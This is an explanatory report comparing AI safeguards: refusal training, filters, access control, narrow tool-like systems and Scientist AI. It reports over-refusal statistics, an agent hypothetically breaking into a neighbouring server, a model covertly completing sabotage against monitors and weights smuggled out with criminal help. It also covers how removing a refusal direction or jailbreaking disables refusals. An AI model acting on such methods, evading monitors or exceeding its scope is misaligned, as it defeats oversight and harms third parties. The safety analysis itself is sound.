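# Narrow scope, external filters, access control and defensive AI as alternatives to alignment training

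## Alignment training and the other places to put a safeguard

AI safeguards are measures that keep an AI system from doing serious harm, whether through deliberate misuse or through behavior nobody wanted. The most familiar kind is alignment training, which shapes what a model tends to do so that it acts as its developers and users intend. One part of it, which most chatbot users have encountered, is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

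Besides alignment training, there are four places to put a safeguard. Scope restriction limits what a system can do at all, either by leaving things out of its training or by withholding permissions. An external filter is a separate component that checks requests or answers and can block them, whatever the main model would do. Access control gives different users different capabilities. Defensive AI strengthens an attacker's likely targets rather than changing the model, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before anyone exploits them.

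### How developers make and deploy a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers run huge amounts of text through the network and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Most of the finished model's knowledge of chemistry, French or web servers comes from this stage. A pretrained model can continue a text fluently but is a poor assistant.

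Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers and train it to produce similar ones. They also have people or other models rate its answers, then train it to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. For code and mathematics, an automatic check can replace the rater. Most alignment training happens during post-training, including training the model to refuse some requests. Further training of an already trained model is generally called fine-tuning, and it takes far less data and computing than pretraining. This makes it easier for a hospital to adapt a model to its own records, but also for someone to remove the model's refusals.

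The public then uses a system built around the model, with standing instructions, user accounts, and logs that staff or software can monitor for abuse. The system may also give the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line. A model that uses such tools to work through a task in many steps is called an agent. The system often includes classifiers, which are programs, usually smaller models, that sort their input into categories. Here, a classifier typically estimates the probability that a message is harmful, and the developer sets the probability above which the system blocks it. Most external filters are classifiers of this kind.

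### One request, followed through the chain

In December 2025 the developers of React, a popular library for building websites, disclosed a critical flaw in React Server Components. The flaw, CVE-2025-55182, lets an attacker run commands on someone else's server. Suppose a security engineer at a company with affected servers wants to know whether the repair has worked. An ordinary way to find out is to try a proof of concept, a small program that exploits the flaw, on a test machine, so the engineer asks an AI system to write one. The request is dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends, because an attacker could ask for the same program in the same words.

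This request comes from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), which also gives the answers that customers at different access levels receive.

Pretraining gave the model a working knowledge of programming and of how earlier flaws worked. A developer could have removed material on exploiting software before training began, but the engineer needs much of the same knowledge for defence. The request also contains two links to public descriptions of the flaw, so a model with a browser could read about it even if its training data stopped before December 2025.

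Next comes refusal training. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 declines to write the exploit and offers safer help instead, such as a scanner that checks which version is installed and rules for searching the server's logs. That is a decent answer, but a partial one. A version number shows that the company installed the update; it does not show that the attack now fails. (Such refusals are also brittle, and a determined user can often get round them.)

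Sometimes a filter prevents the engineer from getting an answer from the model. Instead, the chat shows a notice that the system has flagged it for possible cybersecurity risk, with an invitation to rephrase or apply for authorisation. To the user, this feels much like a refusal from the model, but the developer can loosen a filter for one customer and leave it in force for everyone else. The model's refusals come from its weights, and changing them reliably may take more training.

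A safeguard can also depend on who is asking. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.5 writes a vulnerable demonstration server, the exploit and the documentation, and runs the test, for a customer OpenAI has vetted. In the second example, the user asks for the exploit to run a harmless command on a live internet address. GPT-5.5 declines, even for the vetted customer, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant that OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive rather than much more capable, complies. These programmes change quickly. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI had three access levels, named Standard, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and it relaxed the safeguards on its newest general models only for organisations approved for Red.

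The two examples also show why tools matter. A chatbot without tools can write an exploit, but an agent with a command line and a network connection can also run it. Whatever the AI company allows, the engineer's employer controls what the agent can reach, and can run it in an isolated environment connected only to the test server. A mistyped address or an agent that strays from its task then can't damage other systems. This follows the security principle of least privilege, giving a program only the permissions its task needs.

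The last safeguard, updating the vulnerable software, is outside the AI system. In its alert *Critical Vulnerability in React Server Components and Next.js*, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore lists the affected versions of three software packages and tells administrators to update immediately. The exploit doesn't work against a properly updated server, no matter who has it or which model wrote it. Until a server is updated, it is at greater risk than before the disclosure, because attackers can use both the announcement and the fix to locate the vulnerability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this period the patch gap. AI can help both defenders trying to shorten it and attackers trying to exploit it.

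### Misuse and misalignment

So far the model has done roughly what its developer wanted, and the only doubt has been about the user. Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system as a tool. The other danger is misalignment, where a system pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers and users did not want. Suppose the engineer is honest, but the agent cannot reach the test server and, without being asked, breaks into a neighbouring one to finish the job.

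*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a long statement of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, distinguishes misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. In misuse it is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI. The paper defines misalignment more narrowly than many writers do, as harm that the system knowingly causes against the developer's intent, and classes unknowing harm as a mistake. This narrower definition matters less for choosing safeguards than it may seem. Isolating a test server, for example, guards against both kinds of harm, and it is often hard to tell afterwards which occurred.

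In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that future AI agents with general intelligence would pose catastrophic risks if misaligned and a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse if aligned. A system that faithfully does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do terrible things. They think that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse, though some approaches could, in principle, avoid this tradeoff. The risk of misuse depends heavily on whose wishes the training serves. Refusal training is meant to make a model follow the developer's rules when the user's wishes conflict with them, so it is the part of alignment training that bears most directly on misuse.

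The other measures also protect against some risks better than others. Vetting the engineer gives no information about what the agent will do once it has a command line. A filter that looks for harmful requests will miss an agent that misbehaves after an innocent request, so it would have to check the agent's actions too. The sealed environment, by contrast, contains a misbehaving agent but doesn't stop a thief from copying the finished exploit out of the chat window and using it elsewhere.

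Shah and colleagues plan two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train an aligned model. The second is to assume that this has failed and treat the model as an untrusted insider. They add that misalignment can combine with misuse, as when a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights. A developer then needs safeguards against both.

### Closed and open weights

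Which safeguards keep working depends on whether a model is closed or open-weight. A closed model's weights stay on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and users send the model messages through a website or a programming interface. An open-weight model's weights are available for anyone to download, run and retrain.

Developers lose control over several safeguards when they release a model's weights, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026). A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can switch it off. Users can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests. The paper argues that someone with enough data and effort can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim of tamper resistance is to increase the data and effort required. The developer also can't monitor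 how people use the copies or take them back. When an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, the company restored the earlier version. It can't do the same for copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with millions of downloads a month.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists several advantages of open weights. An organisation can run the model privately without sending data to the provider, adapt it to a task, and rely on it not to change, and researchers can study its internals. But the institute also warns that monitoring, classifiers and bans on abusive users all require control over access, which the developer permanently gives up by releasing the weights.

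Access control can still delay the spread of a dangerous capability, which is useful mainly if defenders use the extra time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the developer Z.ai held back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, and let selected security partners use it in the meantime. By October, Epoch AI's running tracker *Open-weight models* ranked GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model for cyber work, six to seven months behind the closed models. So a capability that closed-model companies reserve for vetted customers may be available to everyone within a year.

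The distinction between open-weight and closed models is also not strict. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an interface, so customers can tamper with it without downloading the weights. Anyone who steals closed weights effectively has an open-weight model.

| Measure | What it changes | Against a harmful user | Against a misaligned model | Once the weights are public |
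|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | What the model tends to do | Refusals, while they hold | Its main purpose | Retraining can undo it |
| Scope restriction through training data | What the model knows | Helps on the subjects left out | Takes away some means of harm | Lasts until someone teaches the model the subject |
| Scope restriction through permissions | What the system can touch | Limits actions, not advice | Limits the damage | Each operator sets its own |
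| External filter | What passes in and out | Its main purpose | Helps if it also checks the model's actions | The operator can switch it off |
| Access control | Who gets which capability | Keeps out most unvetted users | Little effect | Ends |
| Defensive AI | How much an attack achieves | Helps whoever attacks | Helps where the route of attack is the same | Still works |

### Questions to ask of a safeguard

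The danger a safeguard is meant to address should be stated precisely enough to test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to begin by writing down what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. "Prevent cyber misuse" is too loose, but a tester can try to break a requirement such as "An unvetted customer must not obtain a working exploit for CVE-2025-55182." The institute wrote these principles for misuse, so an organisation that deploys agents needs a second requirement stating what the agent must be unable to do even if it tries.

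Safeguards can also burden honest users. For a filter, this burden is measured partly by the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. That rate leaves out the delay while a customer waits for approval, and the people who give up and turn to a model with no safeguards. It is also an average, so it doesn't show which users are affected most. In security work the most useful honest requests look very much like attacks, so the engineer in the example will get far more refusals than someone planning a holiday.

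Users, customers and developers can all remove or bypass a safeguard without changing the model's weights. A user may find a jailbreak, a way of prompting the system to produce what its safeguards should block. Under the Daybreak programme, OpenAI approves an organisation, and the organisation's own administrators then choose which staff or projects get the relaxed safeguards. The developer can also loosen a filter, perhaps because too many customers complained.

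Users complain when a safeguard wrongly blocks them, but a harmful request that gets through looks like ordinary use in the records. Developers therefore have to look for failures by monitoring use and hiring people to attack the system (red-teaming). Shah and colleagues suggest giving those testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, since a real attacker may put in much more effort than they can. The UK AI Security Institute wants outsiders involved and the tests repeated, because new jailbreaks can defeat a safeguard that worked at release. The developer of an open-weight model can do all of this before release but almost none of it afterwards. It has no logs of what people do with their copies, so the first sign of failure may be the harm itself.

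## What refusal training can be relied on to do

Most AI systems that the public uses already contain a model trained to refuse some requests, so any other safeguard should be judged by what it adds. After training, refusals require little extra computation because no second model has to run beside the first. The weaknesses of refusal training come partly from how developers teach refusals and partly from the limited information available to the model about the person asking.

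### How developers teach a model to refuse

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a suitable refusal, and adjust the model's weights to make those refusals more likely. They mix in ordinary requests with helpful answers, since a model trained only on refusals would learn to refuse everything. The model learns by imitating good answers, without seeing examples of bad ones to avoid.

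In preference optimisation, each training example contains a request and two answers, one marked as better, and training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. One version, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), combines ordinary imitation of the better answer with a penalty that shrinks as the odds of that answer rise relative to the odds of the worse one. The odds of an answer are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives it, adjusted for its length. ORPO uses a fixed set of answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes new answers during training and a person or another model scores them.

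Developers can also train a model to reason about a request before answering it. In supervised training, each example includes a written explanation of why the request is safe or harmful, followed by the answer. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its models to reason. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document describing the new model's safety tests, the company says this reasoning helps its models follow its written policies. A written policy can make finer distinctions than a set of examples can, such as allowing help with detecting an attack but not with carrying it out. But reasoning takes extra time and computing, because the model has to write more text before each answer.

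### How a model computes a refusal

As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept often corresponds roughly to a direction. To find a refusal direction, they run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and subtract one average from the other:

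*refusal direction = average activations on harmful prompts − average activations on harmless prompts*

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, use two checks from earlier work by Andy Arditi and colleagues to show that this difference helps cause refusal and is not just a by-product of it. Adding the direction to the activations on a harmless prompt should make the model refuse, and removing it on a harmful prompt should make the model comply. In all four models that Coalson and Hong tested this way, removing one direction sharply increased harmful answers.

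Later research found that refusal involves several directions, and that recognising harm is partly separate from acting on it. Coalson and Hong found that the extra directions did not keep refusals working once the main one was gone. They also studied six kinds of jailbreak that looked very different to a reader, and found that all of them weakened the same internal signal, by as much as 83%.

A model can refuse thousands of differently worded requests and still depend on one fragile mechanism to do so. Counting refusals won't reveal this unless the test includes an attack that happens to exploit that mechanism.

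### Three training methods compared

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared training methods on three open-weight base models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, which had only been pretrained. They trained separate copies with supervised examples, with examples that included reasoning, and with ORPO. They then tested the resulting models on 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak. To measure over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests, they used 250 prompts from XSTest, a set of innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

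In each cell below, the first figure is the share of attacks that succeeded and the second is the share of harmless prompts the model refused. Lower is better for both.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| Supervised examples | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| Examples with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
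| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

Plain supervised training did badly at both stopping attacks and answering harmless prompts. ORPO stopped the most attacks, but all three ORPO models refused about a third of the harmless prompts. The Gemma model trained on reasoning refused almost no harmless prompts but let through more than a third of the attacks. Some of ORPO's advantage may come from its training data, because it needs pairs of answers and the researchers had to build a different set of prompts for it.

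The measured success rate also depends on the choice of attack. Attacks succeeded against the reasoning-trained Llama model 45.3% of the time on WildJailbreak but only 6.7% of the time on a second collection of 420 prompts, so a developer who ran only the second test would think the model fairly safe.

Nguyen and colleagues wanted refusals that did not depend on a few components, could be strengthened without damaging the model's general ability, and could be corrected with small edits. None of the methods achieved all three. When the researchers strengthened the refusal direction in the supervised Llama model, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 35.5% to 16.5%, and strengthening it further reduced the score to zero. Gemma's scores fell much less. Weakening refusal in the ORPO version of Gemma cut over-refusal from 31.2% to 20.4%, with only a slight increase in successful attacks.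 But editing a single component either achieved little or made the model repeat itself.

The study tested small models and left out reinforcement learning, which the leading companies use heavily, so its exact percentages are weak evidence about GPT-6 or the newest Claude models. The measurements are also noisy. When the researchers ran the same Gemma model twice, its response to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. The broader warning is still sound. Two models with similar refusal rates can fail in quite different circumstances, and a mistake in either may be hard to correct without retraining.

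### Building redundant refusals

Engineers call a safety mechanism fail-open if it stops blocking when a fault occurs, and fail-closed if it keeps blocking. Coalson and Hong call today's refusals fail-open because losing one internal signal is enough to make a model comply. They propose training models to have several independent ways of refusing.

Their method repeats the same steps ten times. First, they find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing. They add it to a list and block every direction on the list while the model processes harmful prompts. They then train the model to refuse anyway, which forces it to develop another mechanism. On harmless prompts nothing is blocked, and a second part of the training keeps the model's answers close to those of the original:

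*total loss = loss on refusing harmful prompts + λ × drift from the original model on harmless prompts*

Training reduces this total, and λ sets how much its second part counts. In a small Gemma model, raising λ from 0 to 2 increased the share of harmless requests the model answered from 40.8% to 94.5%. The attack success rate rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%.

Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, attacks on the retrained models succeeded 1.6% of the time on average. The original models' averages ranged from 10.9% to 47.5%. Four other training methods had averages between 2.1% and 11.1%, and the difference between the new method and the best of them was not statistically significant. Stronger evidence for redundancy comes from one of the Llama models, where removing all ten directions on its list raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 1%. The rate rose to 97% in a comparison model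 whose training had blocked only one direction at a time.

The retrained models answered 88.5% of harmless requests, more than any of the rivals. That figure averages everyday requests, which they nearly always answered, with XSTest's requests, which are harmless but sound dangerous. On XSTest alone, the five models answered about 80% on average, down from 92% before the training. The rivals answered only 46% to 61%, so the method is an improvement, but a security team would care most about the requests it handles worst. The 50 XSTest prompts used for testing came from the same collection as 200 of the training prompts, which probably inflates the result. One kind of attack still succeeded 21.5% of the time against the larger Gemma model.

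Some of what the training created is still unexplained. Only the first five directions were clearly active when the Llama model was given harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds produced mechanisms that don't correspond to a direction. Extra mechanisms may make a model harder to jailbreak with a prompt, but someone who has the weights can still try to retrain it.

### Refusals in the newest models

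Leading companies test much larger models, but they use private sets of prompts, so their figures can't be used to rank the models. OpenAI mainly measures safe completion, the share of cases in which the model's answer and actions stay within its policies. A model can complete a request safely by helping with the harmless part, as GPT-5.5 did when it offered the security engineer a version scanner instead of an exploit. OpenAI runs these tests with the outside filters off and picks conversations that earlier models handled badly. It found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was both safer on harmful requests and more helpful on legitimate ones than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Better training can therefore reduce both unsafe answers and over-refusal.

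Anthropic reports that in tests of cybersecurity requests to its coding agent, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. The larger Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic, had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model on general requests. Opus 5 also handled harmful requests better in Anthropic's app, where the standing instructions include safety guidance, than through the programming interface without such instructions, so a product built on the interface may not behave like the app.

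Over-refusal spreads in a similar way. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, studied how models respond to requests for political criticism. It warns in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) that an underlying model's refusals of such requests can suppress speech in every product built on it, and that users may not realise why.

Refusals can also disappear from one version to the next. In one test before GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio measured whether the model, acting as an agent, would help someone evade the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, even with OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off, but an early version of the new model refused only 2.1% (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied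 an updated version that refused them all.

With the full safeguards on, every version blocked the task, so a test of the finished product would have missed the problem. The problem would still have mattered, because a jailbreak might defeat the classifiers and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers. Anyone relying on both refusal training and classifiers needs to test each new version of the model with the classifiers off.

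Even a defence with a high success rate can fail when an attacker can keep trying. Astra's score against prompt injection, in which malicious instructions are hidden in text that an agent reads, rose to 99.79% from its predecessor's 96.23%. At that rate, about one attack in 480 still succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that the defence survives *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so 500 attempts would give an attacker about a 65% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and some tasks are much easier to attack than others. But the calculation shows why OpenAI, in its tests of longer jailbreak conversations, counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt in a given budget.

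### Is safety a property of the model?

Better training cannot give a model information it has no access to. In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this limit as the basis for a broader argument against relying on models to prevent misuse. They point out that a phishing email can look just like an ordinary work email, perhaps with a deadline and a request to open an attachment. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model does not receive. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write emails.

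Narayanan and Kapoor say much the same about biology and disinformation. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about general biology, and a propagandist can put an accurate news summary in a misleading context. None of this requires a jailbreak, so a model with perfectly robust refusals would have the same problem. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners. They also favour monitoring accounts, because an analyst who can review hundreds of requests has far more evidence than a model judging one.

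They allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. Reproducing memorised copyrighted text is another exception. At first they also listed intimate images made without a person's consent, but they withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that the model can't know whether the person consented. They still think it reasonable for a developer to block all nude images, because users would lose much less than if it blocked all emails.

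That correction implies that a model can usefully refuse even when it lacks the decisive fact, provided that refusing the whole category does little damage. Whether a blanket refusal is justified depends on how bad the harm would be and how many legitimate users would lose out. Refusing to help anyone in the general public evade DNA screening looks easy to justify.

The biology example is also dated. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the information was readily available online and the laboratory work was the hard part. SecureBio now finds that GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answers about 61% of the questions it does not refuse on a difficult virology test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The test includes questions drawn from practical laboratory work. Many biology questions still look the same whoever asks them, but answering the wrong person may now do more harm.

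In May 2024, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, which accepts many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejects the general rule. Some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it, and choosing between them takes judgement in each case. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not call alignment useless. Safety engineers have terms for both kinds of work. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "upstream" for work on a general model's behaviour and "downstream" for the safety of a system in its setting, such as a self-driving car on particular roads.

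The security engineer's request for a working exploit supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the main point. Nothing in its wording shows who owns the server, and a liar could give the same explanation as the engineer. Irregular, an AI security company, describes three leading models that refused a request and then accepted one for identical actions with a different introduction. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* therefore recommends judging the technical content of a request instead of the user's stated intent. That would make decisions more consistent, though it wouldn't reveal who the user is. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) suggests testing any information about the user's identity by asking whether an adversary could easily manipulate its source.

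O'Keefe's position fits other parts of the case better. The safer help GPT-5.5 offered is much more useful to a defender than to an attacker, and the model could offer it without knowing who was asking. Its refusal to run the exploit against a live internet address was a guess, since the address might have belonged to the engineer's own company. But refusing was a sensible default when a mistake could damage someone else's server.

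Developers can also give a model some of the missing context. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse more dual-use requests from users whom its systems flag as high-risk. The decision then depends on both the model and the flagging system, and it can only be as accurate as the flag. Proof of employment would help the engineer more than a stricter model would.

### What filters and permissions leave to the model

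Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and say their argument is weaker for other failures. It is weakest when the model itself chooses the harmful action. If the engineer's agent considers breaking into a neighbouring server, a filter on requests won't help, and permissions will prevent the break-in only if someone anticipated that route. An agent trained to stay within its authorised scope may stop before either safeguard is needed.

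OpenAI has some evidence that this training helps. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent Codex, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic likewise found that Sonnet 5 engaged in risky behaviour on its own initiative less often than Sonnet 4.6 did. A filter would not have produced those changes in the models. Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards, and expected the two to be similarly aligned.

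Training can also prepare a model for situations that its developers didn't specify in advance. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger is clear only from the whole exchange, and Astra did significantly better than earlier models. It also resisted jailbreaks from automated attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training, which suggests that it had learned more than how to handle attacks it had already seen.

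None of this sets a hard limit on what a model will do. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) distinguishes alignment, which often depends on context and preferences, from capability control, which aims to prevent some behaviour even when someone is trying to elicit it. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability elsewhere, partly because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

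OpenAI calls alignment its primary lever against misaligned behaviour and uses monitoring as a further layer. Its monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out before acting. Astra has more control over that text than its predecessor, and when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage undetected, it sometimes succeeded. If that trend continues, developers will depend more on the model's training and find it harder to check whether the training worked.

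## Building narrow systems instead of general ones

A developer who can't fully check what training has done to a model can rely less on that training by building a more limited system. The system might cover only one subject, have no goals that outlast the current task, or give answers without being able to act on them. A system can have one of these limits without the others. For example, a chess program pursues a goal but only within chess, and a chatbot without tools can discuss almost any subject but can't run commands.

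### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings.

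According to Karnofsky, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then explains the result to a person, including the likely effects and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action. *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering, which might produce one plan to kill everyone and another to cure all diseases. A person who gets the first plan from a tool can reject it, but an agent that scored it highest would carry it out.

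A tool AI cannot act, but it can be as general and intelligent as its developer likes. Karnofsky thought a tool would have no reason to trick its user, since it would only score options and display them. He believed programmers could separate calculating the best option from acting on it, as they could in nearly all software at the time, and that people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default.

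Developers can separate tools from agents by offering a language model with or without a command line. But because both use the same model, an operator can turn the tool into an agent with a short program that runs the model's suggestions and feeds back the results.

A tool's safety also depends on the person reading its answers. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern warns that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. He also cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's point that a summary may leave out a plan's main drawback. Human review offers no protection when the danger comes from the user.

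### Comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes many specialised systems, which he calls comprehensive AI services, instead of one general agent with lasting goals of its own. One service might translate documents, another design spacecraft and a third look for faults in the designs. Together they could do anything a general agent could, because one of the services would be developing new ones.

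Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system takes in one text, produces another and is then finished. He thinks it could safely have superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, because training it for quality and efficiency would focus that knowledge on the translation. Acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown would help a system with open-ended aims in the world, but not one whose task ends when the translation is done.

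Drexler also separates the development of a system from its use. A separate process would build, test and install a service's replacement, instead of the service redesigning itself. Different services could check each other's work, and he argues that developers can prevent them from colluding. A service that works as a fixed function, always giving the same output for the same input, can't negotiate with another service or adapt to the other's purposes.

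Drexler admits there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Several services working together might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and people could use advanced services to build a dangerous agent deliberately. He also expects services to help people who want to do harm. For example, a translation system with expert knowledge of chemistry could translate a weapons manual.

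### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with Cohen and other colleagues, proposes building AI that is general but has no goals. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the ways a system can act on the world. They argue that people could lose control of a system only if it had all three, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. Their proposed Scientist AI would have great intelligence, no goals and very limited affordances. They restrict two of the three for redundancy, because each is a matter of degree.

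A Scientist AI would answer questions with probabilities. Its world model proposes causal explanations of the available data, and its inference machine weighs them to estimate how likely an answer is. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a probability for each explanation and adjusts it according to the evidence. Given the same starting probabilities and data, every question has one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the listener.

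*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out two requirements for training the central component, called the Predictor. Under the first, most text would enter the training set as a record that a particular person made a claim at a particular time, and the Predictor would estimate whether the claim is true. If someone writes that they would do anything to survive, the Predictor should treat this as evidence about the writer rather than as an example to imitate.

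The second requirement, consequence invariance, is that training must never reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. An election forecast might change how people vote, but training should not reward the Predictor more for one result than another. The Predictor may still learn to predict the effects of its own forecasts. Training a chatbot on users' ratings, by contrast, rewards answers for their effect on the reader.

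A separate program would decide whether to release each answer. It would ask the Predictor how likely some specified harm is if the answer goes out and how likely it is if the answer doesn't, then compare the two:

*added risk = logit P(harm if released) − logit P(harm if withheld)*

Here logit *p* means ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. The program withholds the answer if the added risk reaches a threshold α. On this scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts the same as a rise from 10% to about 53%, since both multiply the odds by roughly ten. A threshold that seems cautious for rare harms can therefore allow a large increase in a harm that is already fairly likely. The rule also depends on silence being safe, which may be false for a medical warning.

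Bengio and his colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. For serious harm to pass the check, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few of the possible Predictors would do so, and that training does not directly favour those few. The proof holds only under these assumptions, and consequence invariance is hard to verify from a system's answers alone. Bengio and his colleagues also specify what the data preparation must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm for it.

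The result doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents built around the Predictor. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described how easily someone could build such an agent by repeatedly asking the Predictor what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then doing it. They proposed having another copy of the Scientist AI check the questions and answers for danger.

The case for Scientist AI is still mainly theoretical. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, proposes experiments to test its assumptions in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). In July 2026 LawZero announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate Scientist AI's core components at scale. LawZero has also published experiments in which existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models could often detect when researchers had disturbed their activations. These results may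 help explain whether models can recognise training, but they don't show that a Scientist AI would work.

LawZero also wants to use the system as a guardrail that checks other companies' agents. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested other forecasting systems in this role, and one of its cases shows what can go wrong. An agent handling an appeal to restore a video asked for a risk forecast before filing a dispute. The forecast was zero, so the agent concluded that it had met all the procedural conditions and went ahead. This guardrail only gave advice, while LawZero's could block actions, but a guardrail that blocks would also have let the action through on a forecast of zero.

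### Will agents displace tools?

Gwern's main objection to tool AI is that people won't stick to it, because agents will do better work. Part of the argument is economic. If people account for a share *h* of the time a process takes, even an instantaneous machine can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. If human review takes half the time, for example, the machine can at most double the speed. The reviewers may also make the results worse. In chess contests between teams of humans and computers, the humans at first improved on the programs' choices, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

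The other part of the argument is that agents can become more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which examples to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next, while a tool is limited to the data it is given. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional strength after learning to predict human moves, but it became superhuman only after playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by choosing not to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well. This argument is about performance, and a buyer might still accept a weaker system to avoid the risk of a harmful action.

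Drexler replies that trial and error during development doesn't require deploying an open-ended agent. Developers can train a service by reinforcement learning and then give it a fixed, limited job. People can also supervise without taking part in the fastest steps, so oversight need not slow everything down. Drexler concludes that self-modifying general agents would offer "no compelling value" over a full set of services.

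Others doubt that the market will choose narrow systems on its own. *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, a 2022 forum post, lists Drexler's proposal among the options that would need international cooperation. Bengio and his co-authors also call for laws and treaties. They argue that science does not need AI agents, because a system that only estimates probabilities can help design experiments. But they expect some developers to build general agents anyway, which is one reason they want a guardrail.

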